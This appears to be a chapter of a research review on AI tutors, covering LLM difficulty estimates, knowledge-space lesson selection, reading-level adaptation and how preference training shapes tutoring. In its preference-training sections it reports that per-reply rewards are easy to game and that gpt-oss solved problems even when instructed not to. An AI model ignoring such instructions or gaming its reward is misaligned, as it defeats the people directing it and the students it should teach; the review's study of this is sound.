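To choose a useful question, a tutor also needs to know how hard it is for students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, to estimate the difficulty of about 4,200 exam questions. The questions came from the SAT (an American college admission test), English reading exams and a medical licensing exam. The researchers compared the ranking from the models' estimates with the actual ranking from students' results, using a correlation that is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relationship.

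The average was 0.28 across all models and exams. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. The models' estimates were closer to each other than to the real figures, so here too a consensus among models would have been misleading. The estimates were also bunched together and generally underestimated how hard students found the questions.

One possible remedy is to have the model imagine being a weak student. When Li and colleagues told the models to answer the questions as a student with a poor grasp of the subject would, they mostly kept getting them right. On the SAT mathematics questions, some models even did slightly better:

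| Model | Match with real difficulty, SAT mathematics | Correct answers, normal instructions | Correct answers, told to be a weak student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.25 | 92.4% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.44 | 91.4% | 91.9% |

Across all the exams, the change was typically less than one percentage point. The models could not imitate a student's lack of knowledge. Kochmar's team had 11 models answer national test questions as typical American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. Kochmar told Education Week (2025) that training generally pushes models towards correct answers. This is also a problem for training tutors on simulated students.

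Averaging GPT-5's difficulty estimates over several roles, from weak student to strong, raised its overall correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think that this mostly cancelled out random variation and doesn't show that the model understood weak students. They didn't give the models examples of real students' mistakes or train them further, either of which might help. The exams were for teenagers and adults, so the results may not apply to grade 4 fractions. The models are now a year old, but GPT-5's weaker results are a reason not to assume that newer ones do better.

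These results suggest that a model overestimates how well a student will do on a question, and the October study suggests that it concludes too much from her mistake. Both problems are smaller if the questions' difficulty is measured from real students' results, as it can be in a program with a fixed set of exercises that thousands of students have tried. An AI tutor can write a new question in seconds, but nobody has answered it before, so a wrong answer could mean either that the student lacks the skill or that the question was harder than it looked.

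## Choosing the next lesson and explaining it at the right level

Suppose the grade 8 girl from Rajasthan is in a class learning to solve equations with fractions, such as x/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, and a tutor has already identified which skills she has mastered. The tutor still has to decide what to teach her next and how to word it. These are separate decisions because a lesson can be too hard for her either in the skills it assumes or in its language.

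### The lessons a student is ready for

Knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985, turns the first decision into a calculation. It needs a list of skills and the prerequisites of each one:

| Skill | Prerequisites |
|---|---|
| Equivalent fractions (1/3 = 2/6) | none |
| Adding and subtracting fractions with the same denominator | none |
| Adding and subtracting fractions with different denominators | both fraction skills above |
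| One-step equations (x + 3 = 7) | none |
| Two-step equations (2x + 3 = 11) | one-step equations |
| Equations with fractions (x/2 + 1/3 = 5/6) | fractions with different denominators, two-step equations |

A student's knowledge state is the set of skills she has mastered. The theory assumes that nobody masters a skill without its prerequisites, so only 16 of the 64 possible combinations of these six skills can be knowledge states. The lessons she is ready for are the skills she hasn't mastered but whose prerequisites she has. The theory calls this set the outer fringe. In symbols, if *K* is her knowledge state,

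outer fringe of *K* = every skill *q* outside *K* for which *K* with *q* added is also a knowledge state.

| Student | Skills mastered | Ready for |
|---|---|---|
| The girl from Rajasthan | fractions with the same denominator, one-step equations | equivalent fractions, two-step equations |
| A classmate who was ill last month | all three fraction skills, one-step equations | two-step equations |
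| A classmate who is weak only in fractions | equivalent fractions, fractions with the same denominator, one-step and two-step equations | fractions with different denominators |
| A classmate on level | everything except the class's lesson | equations with fractions |

None of the four learners can solve the class's equations yet, but only one is ready for the lesson on them. The girl needs three other lessons first and could start two of them today.

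The theory doesn't rank those two skills. In TNTP's simulation, students gained most when they worked on the most advanced skill they were ready for. For her, that would probably be two-step equations, which would also bring her closer to her class's work. She would still have to go back to equivalent fractions at some point, because the class's lesson requires them.

### How well models find the next lesson

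Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, tested whether language models can work out the outer fringe. They used four groups of tasks on linear functions from Swiss secondary schools, with 23 tasks and 50 knowledge states in all. For each state, six models were given the list of tasks and the ones the student had mastered, and had to name every task she was ready for and no others. The researchers ran each case in September 2026 with four kinds of instructions and the list in two orders, which produced 2,400 responses.

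| What the model received besides the student's state | Responses exactly right |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tasks | 61.3% |
| Descriptions, and an instruction to work out the prerequisites first | 62.8% |
| Descriptions and the prerequisites | 96.3% |
| Descriptions and a list of all possible knowledge states | 98.2% |

Claude Fable 5 did best from descriptions alone, at 76%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worst, at 51%. When given the prerequisites, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash got every case right. The hardest group of tasks was about the slope of a line. The models got 36% of these right from descriptions alone, 26% when they had to work out the prerequisites first, and 98.5% when they were given them.

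A response counted as wrong if it missed a single task, which is stricter than a tutor needs, because a tutor only has to find one suitable lesson at a time. With descriptions alone, the student was ready for about 80% of the tasks that models recommended. That is better than 61%, but one unsuitable lesson in five is still a lot for a student who has already spent years on such lessons. On the other hand, the student had mastered everything in four of the 50 states, and the models always got those right. Without these easy cases, the 61.3% falls to about 58%.

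Some of the errors may come from not knowing a school's teaching order rather than from poor mathematics. A prerequisite can come from the mathematics itself, as when finding a line's equation from its graph requires finding its slope. It can also come from the order in which a school teaches topics, which a model can't know unless someone supplies it. Steiner and Hochweber don't separate the two kinds. The tasks also covered one small area, with at most seven in a group, so a map of several grades of arithmetic might be easier or harder for models to handle.

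### Where to keep the map of skills

If a tutor has both the prerequisites for each skill and the student's knowledge state, it doesn't need a language model to find the next lesson. A few lines of ordinary code can check the prerequisites without error. Steiner and Hochweber used such code to produce their answer key, and they note that a model that scores 100% has only matched the code.

It therefore makes sense for a conventional program to store the map of skills and the record of what each student has mastered, and to choose the lesson from them. The language model would explain the lesson and talk with the student. Mindspark already worked this way, except that it didn't converse with students. A fixed map also lets a teacher see why the tutor chose a lesson and correct a wrong prerequisite. For school mathematics, curriculum experts can write the map, or researchers can estimate it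 from students' results, as TNTP did for algebra.

A general chatbot must handle any subject a user brings up, so it has no ready-made map of prerequisites. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026), a language model draws one for each new request. A small separate program then chooses the next topic, and the language model asks the student questions on it and judges whether she understood. The researchers trained the small program by trial and error on simulated students. It earned 10 points when a student mastered the whole subject and lost 0.1 points for every turn before that, up to a limit of 100 turns.

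This system brought more simulated students to full mastery, and in fewer turns, than leading language models working alone. But the simulated students used in training could never answer correctly when they lacked a prerequisite. The simulation thus assumed the model's map was correct, so the results can't show whether the map would suit real learners. They do support having a separate program choose the topic once a good map exists.

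Even with a perfect map, a tutor needs a correct diagnosis of what the student knows. The benchmark by Steiner and Hochweber gave every model the student's true knowledge state, but a real tutor has only an estimate. If that estimate wrongly counts equivalent fractions as mastered, the rule will move the girl on to fractions with different denominators, which she can't yet do.

Small doubts about individual skills also add up when a lesson depends on several of them. Suppose a tutor treats a skill as mastered when it estimates at least an 85% chance that the student has it, and its estimate for every skill is exactly 85%. If the skills were independent, the chance that the student has both prerequisites for a two-skill lesson would be 0.85², or 72%. For the class's equations, which depend on all five of the other skills, it would be 0.85⁵, or 44%. In practice the chances are higher, because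 a student who has one skill is more likely to have the others. Still, a tutor would do well to ask a quick question about each prerequisite before starting a lesson that depends on many of them.

### Whether information about a student changes the teaching

An AI tutor may have the right information about a student and still teach everyone the same way. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested this with 75 moments from lessons in which parents helped their children solve equations on an older tutoring program. Language models suggested what the parent should say next. The researchers then removed one piece of information at a time, such as the student's errors or the skills involved, and measured how much the meaning of the suggestions changed.

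Removing the errors significantly changed the suggestions of only one model, Llama3-70B. It had no significant effect on the suggestions of GPT-4o or the smaller Llama3-8B, and the list of skills had no significant effect on any model's suggestions. If these results hold, a model given a good diagnosis can still produce much the same advice as it would without one.

They are weak evidence, however. All three models date from 2024, and with 15 tests, a single significant result could easily be luck. The method may also have missed real adaptation. The effect of removing the errors counted as significant only if the advice changed by more than the usual difference between two randomly paired pieces of advice, and most of those pairs concerned different moments. A model could have taken the errors into account and still failed that test, because its advice with and without them was about the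 same equation.

In *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors*, Barlog, Craig and Peng (2026) examined the order in which newer models introduce ideas. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 questions from a beginners' programming course, along with what the student already knew. Using a map of 85 programming concepts, they checked whether each prerequisite appeared in the reply before the concept that depended on it. On average, prerequisites came first in only 50 to 61% of the checks, depending on the model.

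This measure is crude because it relies on keywords, and a good explanation may name the new idea before going back to an older one. When the researchers showed the models their scores and had them rewrite 62 weak replies, the new versions contained far more worked examples and step-by-step guidance, but the order of concepts got slightly worse. Adding help seems to be easier for models than deciding which ideas a particular student needs first.

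Most research on AI tutors doesn't examine the whole chain from diagnosis to learning. For *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review from October 2026, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) checked 88 studies for each part of it:

| What the study included | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| An explicit teaching strategy | 62 |
| A result for the learner or the task | 34 |
| An explicit estimate of the learner's state | 20 |
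| A teaching decision based on that estimate | 14 |
| All of these together | 9 |

Researchers who built an estimate of what the learner knows used it in 14 of 20 cases. Never building one was the more common problem. The nine complete studies don't necessarily show that adapting to the learner works, because Adak and colleagues recorded only whether each part was present, so a study could qualify without comparing its tutor with one that ignored the learner's state.

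### Adjusting the difficulty in Taipei

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, reports a five-month trial in which students at ten Taipei high schools took a Python programming course in 2025. They all had the same lessons and chatbot, which gave hints and avoided giving away answers. Half of them, chosen at random, got the same fixed series of practice problems in each of the ten modules, ordered from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

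The program described each student's progress in a module with three numbers: how well she performed at the start, how quickly she improved, and how good she could eventually become. It kept many possible combinations of these numbers and gave more weight to those that better matched her work so far. Before each problem, it simulated many sequences of difficulty, found the one with the best predicted result, and gave her the first problem in that sequence.

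A language model read each student's attempts and estimated how many were serious. Marking them only as right or wrong would have given the program little information, because beginners' code rarely works on the first try. The model also rated each student's conversations with the chatbot, distinguishing students who asked what a piece of code meant from those who just wanted the answer.

At the end, students took a written exam in person, without AI. Students who had worked on adapted problems scored 0.15 SD higher (plausible range about 0.02 to 0.28 SD).

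| Group | Effect of adapting the difficulty |
|---|---|
| All 770 students in the analysis | 0.15 SD |
| Beginners in Python | 0.22 SD |
| Students with earlier Python experience | 0.01 SD |
| Less selective schools | 0.17 SD |
| More selective schools | 0.04 SD |

The two groups finished almost the same number of problems, but students with adapted problems spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues think this greater engagement explains nearly all of the gain. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign engagement, and students who learn more may also find it easier to keep going.

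The gain is about as large as in the trials where human teachers grouped children by level, and it is in addition to any benefit from the chatbot, which all students could use. As in the Mindspark trial that blocked the lower grades, the students who started lowest gained most. But the program only chose between easier and harder problems on the current topic, and didn't send anyone back to an earlier module or grade. On average, it chose harder problems than the fixed series did. A student who lacked a skill from an earlier module would have got an easier problem that still required that skill. The trial therefore supports adapting practice to the student, but it doesn't show what an AI tutor could do for someone four grades behind.

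It also can't show how much the language model's reading of the students' work added, because the comparison was with a fixed series rather than a program that adapted only to whether answers were right or wrong.

### Explanations written for a school level

The simplest way to adapt an explanation is to name the student's level in the request. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer questions such as why leaves change colour three times each, for people with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Adult raters then guessed the intended level from the answers alone.

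Raters judged GPT-4's explanations for 400 questions to be at the intended level only about half the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing among three levels. Explanations that the researchers collected from suitable websites for 40 of the questions matched the intended level 79% of the time. Most of GPT-4's answers seemed to be for high school students, whoever they were meant for.

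| Level requested from GPT-4 | Sentences per answer | Words per sentence | Reading ease (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 4.6 | 18.4 | 54 |
| High school | 7.1 | 19.2 | 46 |
| Graduate school | 8.5 | 20.0 | 35 |
| None | 5.1 | 19.4 | 41 |

The reading-ease score combines sentence length with the number of syllables per word. By the usual conversion, a score of 54 corresponds to the last years of high school, so even the elementary answers were too hard for most children. The model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, wrote shorter answers for them and used more common words, but its sentences were almost as long. Three smaller models also failed to reach an elementary reading level.

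Further training can fix much of this. In *Classroom AI*, Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026) collected answers written in many styles, sorted them into six school levels with seven readability formulas, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o mini on each level. On average, these copies hit the intended reading level about 36 percentage points more often than a model that was only given instructions. Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because the researchers used the same formulas to choose the training examples and to score the results. But an eighth formula, not used in training, also showed an improvement, and adult readers mostly ranked the answers in the intended order of difficulty.

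### Keeping to a level during a conversation

A tutor also has to keep to the student's level as the lesson goes on. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) told four small open models to teach Spanish to a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced learner. Each model also played its own student. Across 360 conversations of nine turns each, the tutors' messages were on average easiest for beginners and hardest for advanced learners. But messages at all three levels became longer and harder to read as the conversations went on, and the differences between the levels shrank.

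Part of this drift may come from the simulated students. Their instructions specified only that they were learning Spanish, not how much they knew. A "beginner" could write fluent Spanish, and a tutor that adapted to the student would reasonably make its own Spanish harder. A real beginner's short, faulty sentences might keep the tutor at her level, or at least serve as reminders of it.

A tutor shouldn't depend on one instruction at the start of a long lesson. A developer can repeat the student's level before every reply, or have a separate program check each reply before the student sees it. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan describe an earlier English tutor in which a similar program, trained on exam sentences, picked the most suitable of the model's sentences.

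*MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 770 moments from mathematics videos at which a student might get stuck. One part of the study gave models a fuller description of the student, either as an anxious novice who needed encouragement and very small steps or as an advanced student in a hurry who wanted only the main idea. GPT-5 identified the key mathematical idea in 72% of its replies, but another model rated only 30% as suited to the student described.

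That 30% probably understates how well GPT-5 can adapt. A reply earned the point only if it had both the right tone and the right amount of detail. The benchmark's standard instructions also called for precise, concise replies with "no emotional tone", which conflicts with the request to comfort an anxious novice. If those instructions stayed in place, GPT-5 couldn't have followed both. Still, the result suggests that adding a description of the student to a tutor's existing instructions may have little effect, especially if the two conflict.

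### Simpler words or an easier skill

These studies of wording all kept the topic the same and changed how the model explained it. Some adult readers in the study by Oh and colleagues saw the limits of this. One praised an explanation of a part of computer networking as clear but gave it the lowest mark for young children, because they would struggle with the idea itself. Oh and colleagues agree that their method adjusts the difficulty of the text but doesn't fully address the difficulty of the concept.

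In mathematics the two are easy to tell apart, because a tutor can change either one and leave the other alone:

| | The class's lesson | A prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| Formal wording | Solve x/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. | Write 1/3 as an equivalent fraction with denominator 6. |
| Plain wording | Half of a number plus one third makes five sixths. What is the number? | You cut a cake into six equal slices. How many slices make one third of it? |

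Simplifying a novel can remove much of what a class is meant to study, but simplifying the wording of an equation leaves the mathematics just as hard. The plain version of the class's problem won't help the girl from Rajasthan, because she can't subtract one third from five sixths, but the cake question might.

Other students need only plainer wording. A student who can solve the equation but doesn't know the word "denominator" would waste her time on easier fractions. Since language models often misjudge the cause of an error, a tutor should test for it. It can first restate the same task in plainer words. If the student then solves it, the wording was the obstacle. If not, the tutor can try a prerequisite.

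A tutor with a single grade setting uses the same level to choose lessons and to explain them. The average grade 8 student in Rajasthan is about four grades behind in mathematics but only two in Hindi. A tutor set to grade 4 would choose suitable mathematics for her but might explain it in sentences meant for a much younger child. A tutor set to grade 6 would use suitable language but choose mathematics that is too hard. She needs a tutor that tracks her level in each subject separately and, in mathematics, also tracks individual skills.

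An explanation may do little by itself, even when it covers the right skill in the right words. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested personal explanations of each student's mistakes, written by a language model. Adding these to standard explanations did not detectably improve learning, and neither kind of explanation reliably beat showing only the correct answer. Students learned more of the skills they practised when a tutor responded to each error with guiding questions until they reached the answer themselves. But they also spent nearly twice as long practising, which may account for some of the gain.

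## What training on human preferences rewards

Suppose the grade 8 girl from Rajasthan asks a chatbot how to solve x/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. It could subtract a third from both sides, double the result and tell her that x = 1. Or it could leave the equation for later and ask her how many sixths make one third. The second reply suits her better because she hasn't learned equivalent fractions yet. Which reply she gets depends partly on the chatbot's instructions and partly on preference training, the stage in which a company trains a model to give the kinds of replies people prefer.

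### From a rater's choice to a trained assistant

In preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the replies raters pick. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely.

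Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, apply it to tutoring. If *r*(*x*, A) is the score of reply A to prompt *x*, then

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B))))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the gap is zero, raters are equally likely to choose either reply. Training sets the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible under the formula.

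Suppose 80% of raters prefer the reply that solves the girl's equation, and nothing in the prompt shows what grade of mathematics she has mastered. The formula fits these choices best when it gives that reply a 0.8 chance of being preferred, or odds of 4 to 1. The gap is then the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, in favour of the grade-level reply.

An assistant trained only to maximise this score would give every student the grade-level reply. Developers usually soften this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a common form of the penalty, training multiplies the original odds of the grade-level reply by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1 when β is 1, and 256 to 1 when β is 0.25. A strong penalty keeps some variety in the replies, but it doesn't direct the easier ones to the students who need them, because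 the odds are the same for everyone who sends that prompt.

Now suppose the prompt does state the student's level. In this example, four in five of the students are on grade level, and raters choose the grade-level reply for 95% of them but for only 20% of the students who are far behind. The overall share is still 80%, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%, but the reward model can now learn a different gap for each kind of student:

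| What the prompt reveals | Raters choosing the grade-level reply | Reward gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her level | 80% | 1.39 |
| She is on grade level | 95% | 2.94 |
| She is four grades behind | 20% | −1.39 |

If the prompt states each student's level, the trained assistant would tend to ask the girl the question about sixths and give her classmate the full solution. But this only works if raters take the level into account. If they prefer the grade-level reply for her too, perhaps because it answers the question she asked, stating her level won't change the reply she gets.

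Even when the prompt states the student's level, preference training has three weaknesses as a way to train a tutor. The rater is usually not the student, chooses before anyone has measured what the student learned, and judges one reply instead of a course of lessons.

### Guessing what a student would prefer

It is hard to predict what feedback a particular student will find useful. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tested how well six language models could predict 321 Japanese high-school students' ratings of AI-written feedback on their biology answers. The students had scored the feedback for qualities such as clarity. The difficulty of predicting these ratings matters for training because developers often use language models as cheap substitutes for human raters.

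The best models predicted fairly well which kinds of feedback students liked on average. GPT-5's ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the students' own. For individual students, the correlation was only about 0.1 for many models. Showing a model six of the student's earlier ratings helped, but the best correlation was still only 0.48. The models also tended to overrate feedback that was very detailed or full of symbols, which a student who is behind may be least able to use.

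People find this difficult too. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes a test in which two of its authors read profiles of imaginary students and judged which of two answers each student would prefer. They agreed on 70% of the 204 comparisons, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

Puech and colleagues' solution is to learn each student's preferences as she uses the tutor. For every question, their system shows her answers in two of six teaching styles, such as proofs, worked examples or guiding questions, and she picks one. The system uses the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate each student's preferences separately, starting from what it learned about earlier students. In tests with new students and topics, it closed 44 to 48% of the gap between choosing styles at random and always showing a student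 her two favourites. Language models played the students in these tests, and a preferred style is not the same as a suitable level. Still, the system shows that developers don't have to train one average preference into a tutor for everyone.

### When students choose for themselves

Students may not choose what teaches them most, even though letting them do the rating would solve the problem of guessing. In *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback*, Lee, Bralin and colleagues (2026) surveyed students in a large American university physics course, 1,074 after one quiz and 1,160 after another. Each student had written a short essay on how to solve a quiz problem. GPT-5.1 wrote two comments on it, one for a novice and one for an advanced student, and the student chose between them without being told which was which.

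The researchers counted students as novices if they were below average on every relevant test, and as advanced if they were above average on all of them. Both groups preferred the novice version, although the advanced version was more popular among advanced students than among novices. Students most often chose a comment because it helped them understand the concept better. A reward model trained on these choices would score the novice version higher for both groups, even if the prompt stated each student's level.

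Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was bad at writing for advanced students. That may be right, but the model was also told to use a highly encouraging tone in the novice version, so some students may have chosen that version because it was friendlier. Earlier research they cite found that detailed explanations help novices but can hold back more experienced learners. The surveys can't show whether that happened here, because nobody measured what students learned from either version.

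In the worked example, most raters chose the harder reply, while most of these students chose the easier one. The easier reply doesn't necessarily help students who are behind, because both replies were about the same physics problem and simpler wording can't replace a missing skill.

### Feeling helped and learning more

Students' opinions of a tutor can also differ from its effect on their test scores. Among the 400 adults in *Turning Errors into Successes*, those who got explanations or guiding questions rated their feedback as 0.45 SD more helpful than those who saw only the correct answer, even though the explanations did not reliably teach more. But the guiding questions, which did teach more, got higher ratings than the explanations, so the ratings were still somewhat informative.

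A trial at a high school in Turkey found a larger conflict. In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students one of three kinds of help with mathematics practice (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Some classes had their textbook and notes. Others had a plain chat with GPT-4, which was instructed only to act as a tutor and help solve the problem. A third group had GPT-4 with safeguards, whose instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem and told it to give hints instead of answers.

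An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the sessions in detail. There were four of them, each 90 minutes long, in grades 9 to 11. A teacher first went over a topic, then students practised with the help assigned to their class, and finally they took an exam on very similar problems with no help at all. The table shows the average for the textbook group and the estimated averages for the other two, out of 100:

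| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42 | 27 |
| GPT-4 with safeguards | 64 | 32 |

Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five points. GPT-4 with safeguards raised practice scores by 127% and removed nearly all of the drop in exam scores, but students still learned no more than they would have with a textbook.

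The students misjudged both tutors. Those who used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who used the tutor with safeguards thought they had done significantly better than they had. If developers had trained a tutor on these impressions or on the practice scores, they would not have discovered the harm.

Plain GPT-4 could have hurt students by giving them wrong answers or by doing their work for them. The most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent that message themselves, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its mistakes clearly lowered practice scores. But on the exam, students who had practiced with it did not do detectably worse on problems where it had reasoned incorrectly in the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the main cause of harm was students relying on the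 tutor instead of working through the problems, and the evidence fits that explanation better.

The trial shows what can go wrong when a tutor helps in the way students ask it to. Both tutors used the same model and differed only in their instructions, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. It also provides little evidence about teaching at the right level, because students in each grade practised the same material regardless of what they had mastered.

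### Judging one reply at a time

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) argues that standard preference training rewards the helpfulness of single replies and so penalises a tutor for withholding information, even though withholding it early in a lesson may help the student later. For example, a tutor that responds to a request for an answer with a question gives the student less than she asked for in that reply.

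The problem is worse for a student several grades behind. Asking the girl how many sixths make one third helps only if it starts the lessons she needs before she can solve the equation. A rater who sees only the first reply can't tell whether those lessons will follow or whether the tutor has misunderstood her question. The full solution, by contrast, immediately looks complete and correct.

Raters could judge whole courses instead, but then it would be hard to tell which of the tutor's many replies helped. According to Adak and colleagues, scores for each reply are easy to train on but easy to game, while results measured later are closer to actual learning but much noisier.

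Ratings of single replies may also miss some of what good tutors do. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared 2,444 replies to students' mistakes, written by expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B. The models generally did less than experts to press students to explain their reasoning or check their answers. The models' replies were also longer, more polite and harder to read.

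Even so, the larger models came close to the experts in the quality ratings. Raters judged whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and made clear what to do next. A reply can do all of this without asking the student how she got her answer. Replies that pressed for reasoning tended to get higher ratings, but a model could evidently score well while pressing for it less. This is a loss for a student whose level is unknown, because her explanation may be the best evidence of which earlier skill she is missing.

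These models were older, and a separate program, not a person, estimated how much each reply pressed for reasoning. The comparison also can't show whether preference training caused the difference, because it didn't include the same model with and without that training.

### Asking teachers instead

One remedy is to collect preferences from people who know about teaching, or to tell raters what good teaching should look like. Google's team did both in *LearnLM* (2024). After consulting schools, companies and other organisations, the team decided it couldn't write one definition of good tutoring for every age, subject and culture, so it trained the model to follow written teaching instructions, such as "do not reveal the answer" or "if the user has answered 3 questions correctly, move to the next topic".

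Every training conversation began with such an instruction. Raters labelled how well the model's replies followed it, and the team used the labels to train a reward model, which scored replies during the final stage of training. Learning from example conversations had helped somewhat, but this final stage helped significantly more. The team mixed its data into the general training of Gemini, Google's main model, so that the model could learn to tutor without losing other abilities.

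With this method, a teacher could state the student's level in the instruction, for example that she has mastered grade 4 mathematics and should start with equivalent fractions. Raters would then reward replies that start there. But someone has to find out her level first. If the instruction is only "help this grade 8 student with her homework", a model that follows it perfectly may still teach her at the wrong level.

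To evaluate LearnLM, education experts played students in 49 kinds of lesson, and other experts compared the transcripts. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the version of Gemini it was based on. Each conversation had at least ten messages, so the experts could judge more than a single reply. But the experts playing students already knew the material, so the comparisons can't show whether the lessons would teach a real student anything.

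Google used educators' judgements again in *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025). One participant wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "really understood the student", and another that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "simply gave the answers". Such comments are useful for spotting a tutor that gives away the answers, but they don't measure learning. Google has since tested LearnLM with real students.

Petukhova and Kochmar trained a small reward model specifically to judge replies to mathematics mistakes. They first had people compare replies and agree on what mattered most. Accuracy came first, followed by identifying the mistake and then guiding the student step by step. In one example, a tutor asked for the value of 6 times 9 + 2, and the student answered 99. An earlier scoring system gave top marks to a reply that reminded the student to multiply before adding, but the people comparing replies preferred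 "Great try! What was your first step?"

The people seem to have been right. Adding first would give 6 × 11 = 66, so the reminder about the order of operations doesn't explain how she reached 99. Asking for her first step might reveal what she did.

On 414 pairs of replies, the best version of the new reward model agreed with people's choices 74% of the time, compared with 64% for a general-purpose reward model many times its size. This suggests that general preferences are a poor substitute for judgements about teaching. The true gap is probably smaller, since Petukhova and Kochmar tried many mixtures of training data and picked the one that scored best on those same pairs. Another general model reached 68% when they gave it a short written description of good tutoring.

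The four people who made the choices were also not teachers. All had at least a master's degree in computer science or language technology. Petukhova and Kochmar acknowledge that teachers or students might have different priorities.

*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) later used preferences to train the tutor itself. The researchers built 29,390 pairs of replies by having GPT-5 write a good reply and GPT-4.1 make it worse in some way. They trained models on these pairs without a separate reward model. In a small human evaluation, their best model was competitive with a strong commercial one.

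The five ways of making a reply worse were to add factual errors, overlook the mistake, miss the core misunderstanding, reveal the answer and write unclearly. Teaching at the wrong level was not among them, so a reply about algebra could avoid all five faults even if the student needed help with fractions. The "students" were also language models, whose wrong solutions came from existing datasets, so the pairs contain no real student who is missing several years of mathematics. Developers could add level as a sixth criterion, but they would need data that record what each student has mastered.

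### Whether preference training causes the wrong level

No study appears to have tested directly whether ordinary preference training makes tutors teach at the wrong level. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on preferences, showing each student's test results to the raters for only one copy. Researchers would then have both copies teach students of known levels and record the level of the material each copy chose. Adak and colleagues found that only 15 of the 88 studies in their review trained a model specifically for tutoring.

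Researchers have instead inferred the link from how finished models behave, mainly their habit of giving away answers. *CSTutorBench* (2026), a test of small models as programming tutors, describes a "helpfulness compulsion" in OpenAI's gpt-oss, which tended to solve the problem even when instructed not to. The paper calls this "likely reinforced" by preference training. But three of Google's Gemma models scored at least 75% on giving hints instead of solutions in the same test. Preference training is standard for such assistants, so it probably doesn't make the habit inevitable, and the details of the training seem to matter.

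The evidence about level is weaker. GPT-4 explains most things at a high school level, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to a tendency to write for a general adult reader. Preference training could produce this tendency if most raters were adults judging by their own needs. But GPT-4 also learned from a lot of text written for adults, which could have had the same effect before any rater was involved.

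The worked example shows that preference training can favour one level for everyone when the prompt doesn't include the student's level. However, that limit applies to any kind of training, because no tutor can adapt to a difference it can't detect. The tutor could first ask a few questions to find out the student's level, but raters who judge single replies may mark it down for not answering. A reward based on what the student learns by the end could make those questions worthwhile.

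## Training tutors on how much students learn

Developers can also reward a tutor for what the student can do after the lesson. The tutor teaches the same problem several times, and a test follows each conversation. Training then makes the replies from the conversations with better test results more likely. This is still reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from a test result instead of a rater's choice.

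Real students can't take part on the scale that such training needs, so researchers use a language model as the student. A typical run of one 2026 method used about 25,600 conversations in 10 to 12 hours, each followed by 16 attempts at a test problem. What the tutor learns depends on how the simulated student behaves.

### Rewarding the next right answer

The quickest result to check is whether the student answers the tutor's next question correctly. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, built preference data from predictions of this. They started from conversations in which people had tutored a simulated student in mathematics. At each point they collected four possible replies, one from the human tutor and three from language models. A model trained on such conversations predicted the chance *y* that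 the student would respond correctly to each reply. GPT-4o rated the replies on points such as accuracy and not giving away the answer, which produced a second number *r*, also between 0 and 1. Then

score = 0.5 × *y* + 0.5 × *r*.

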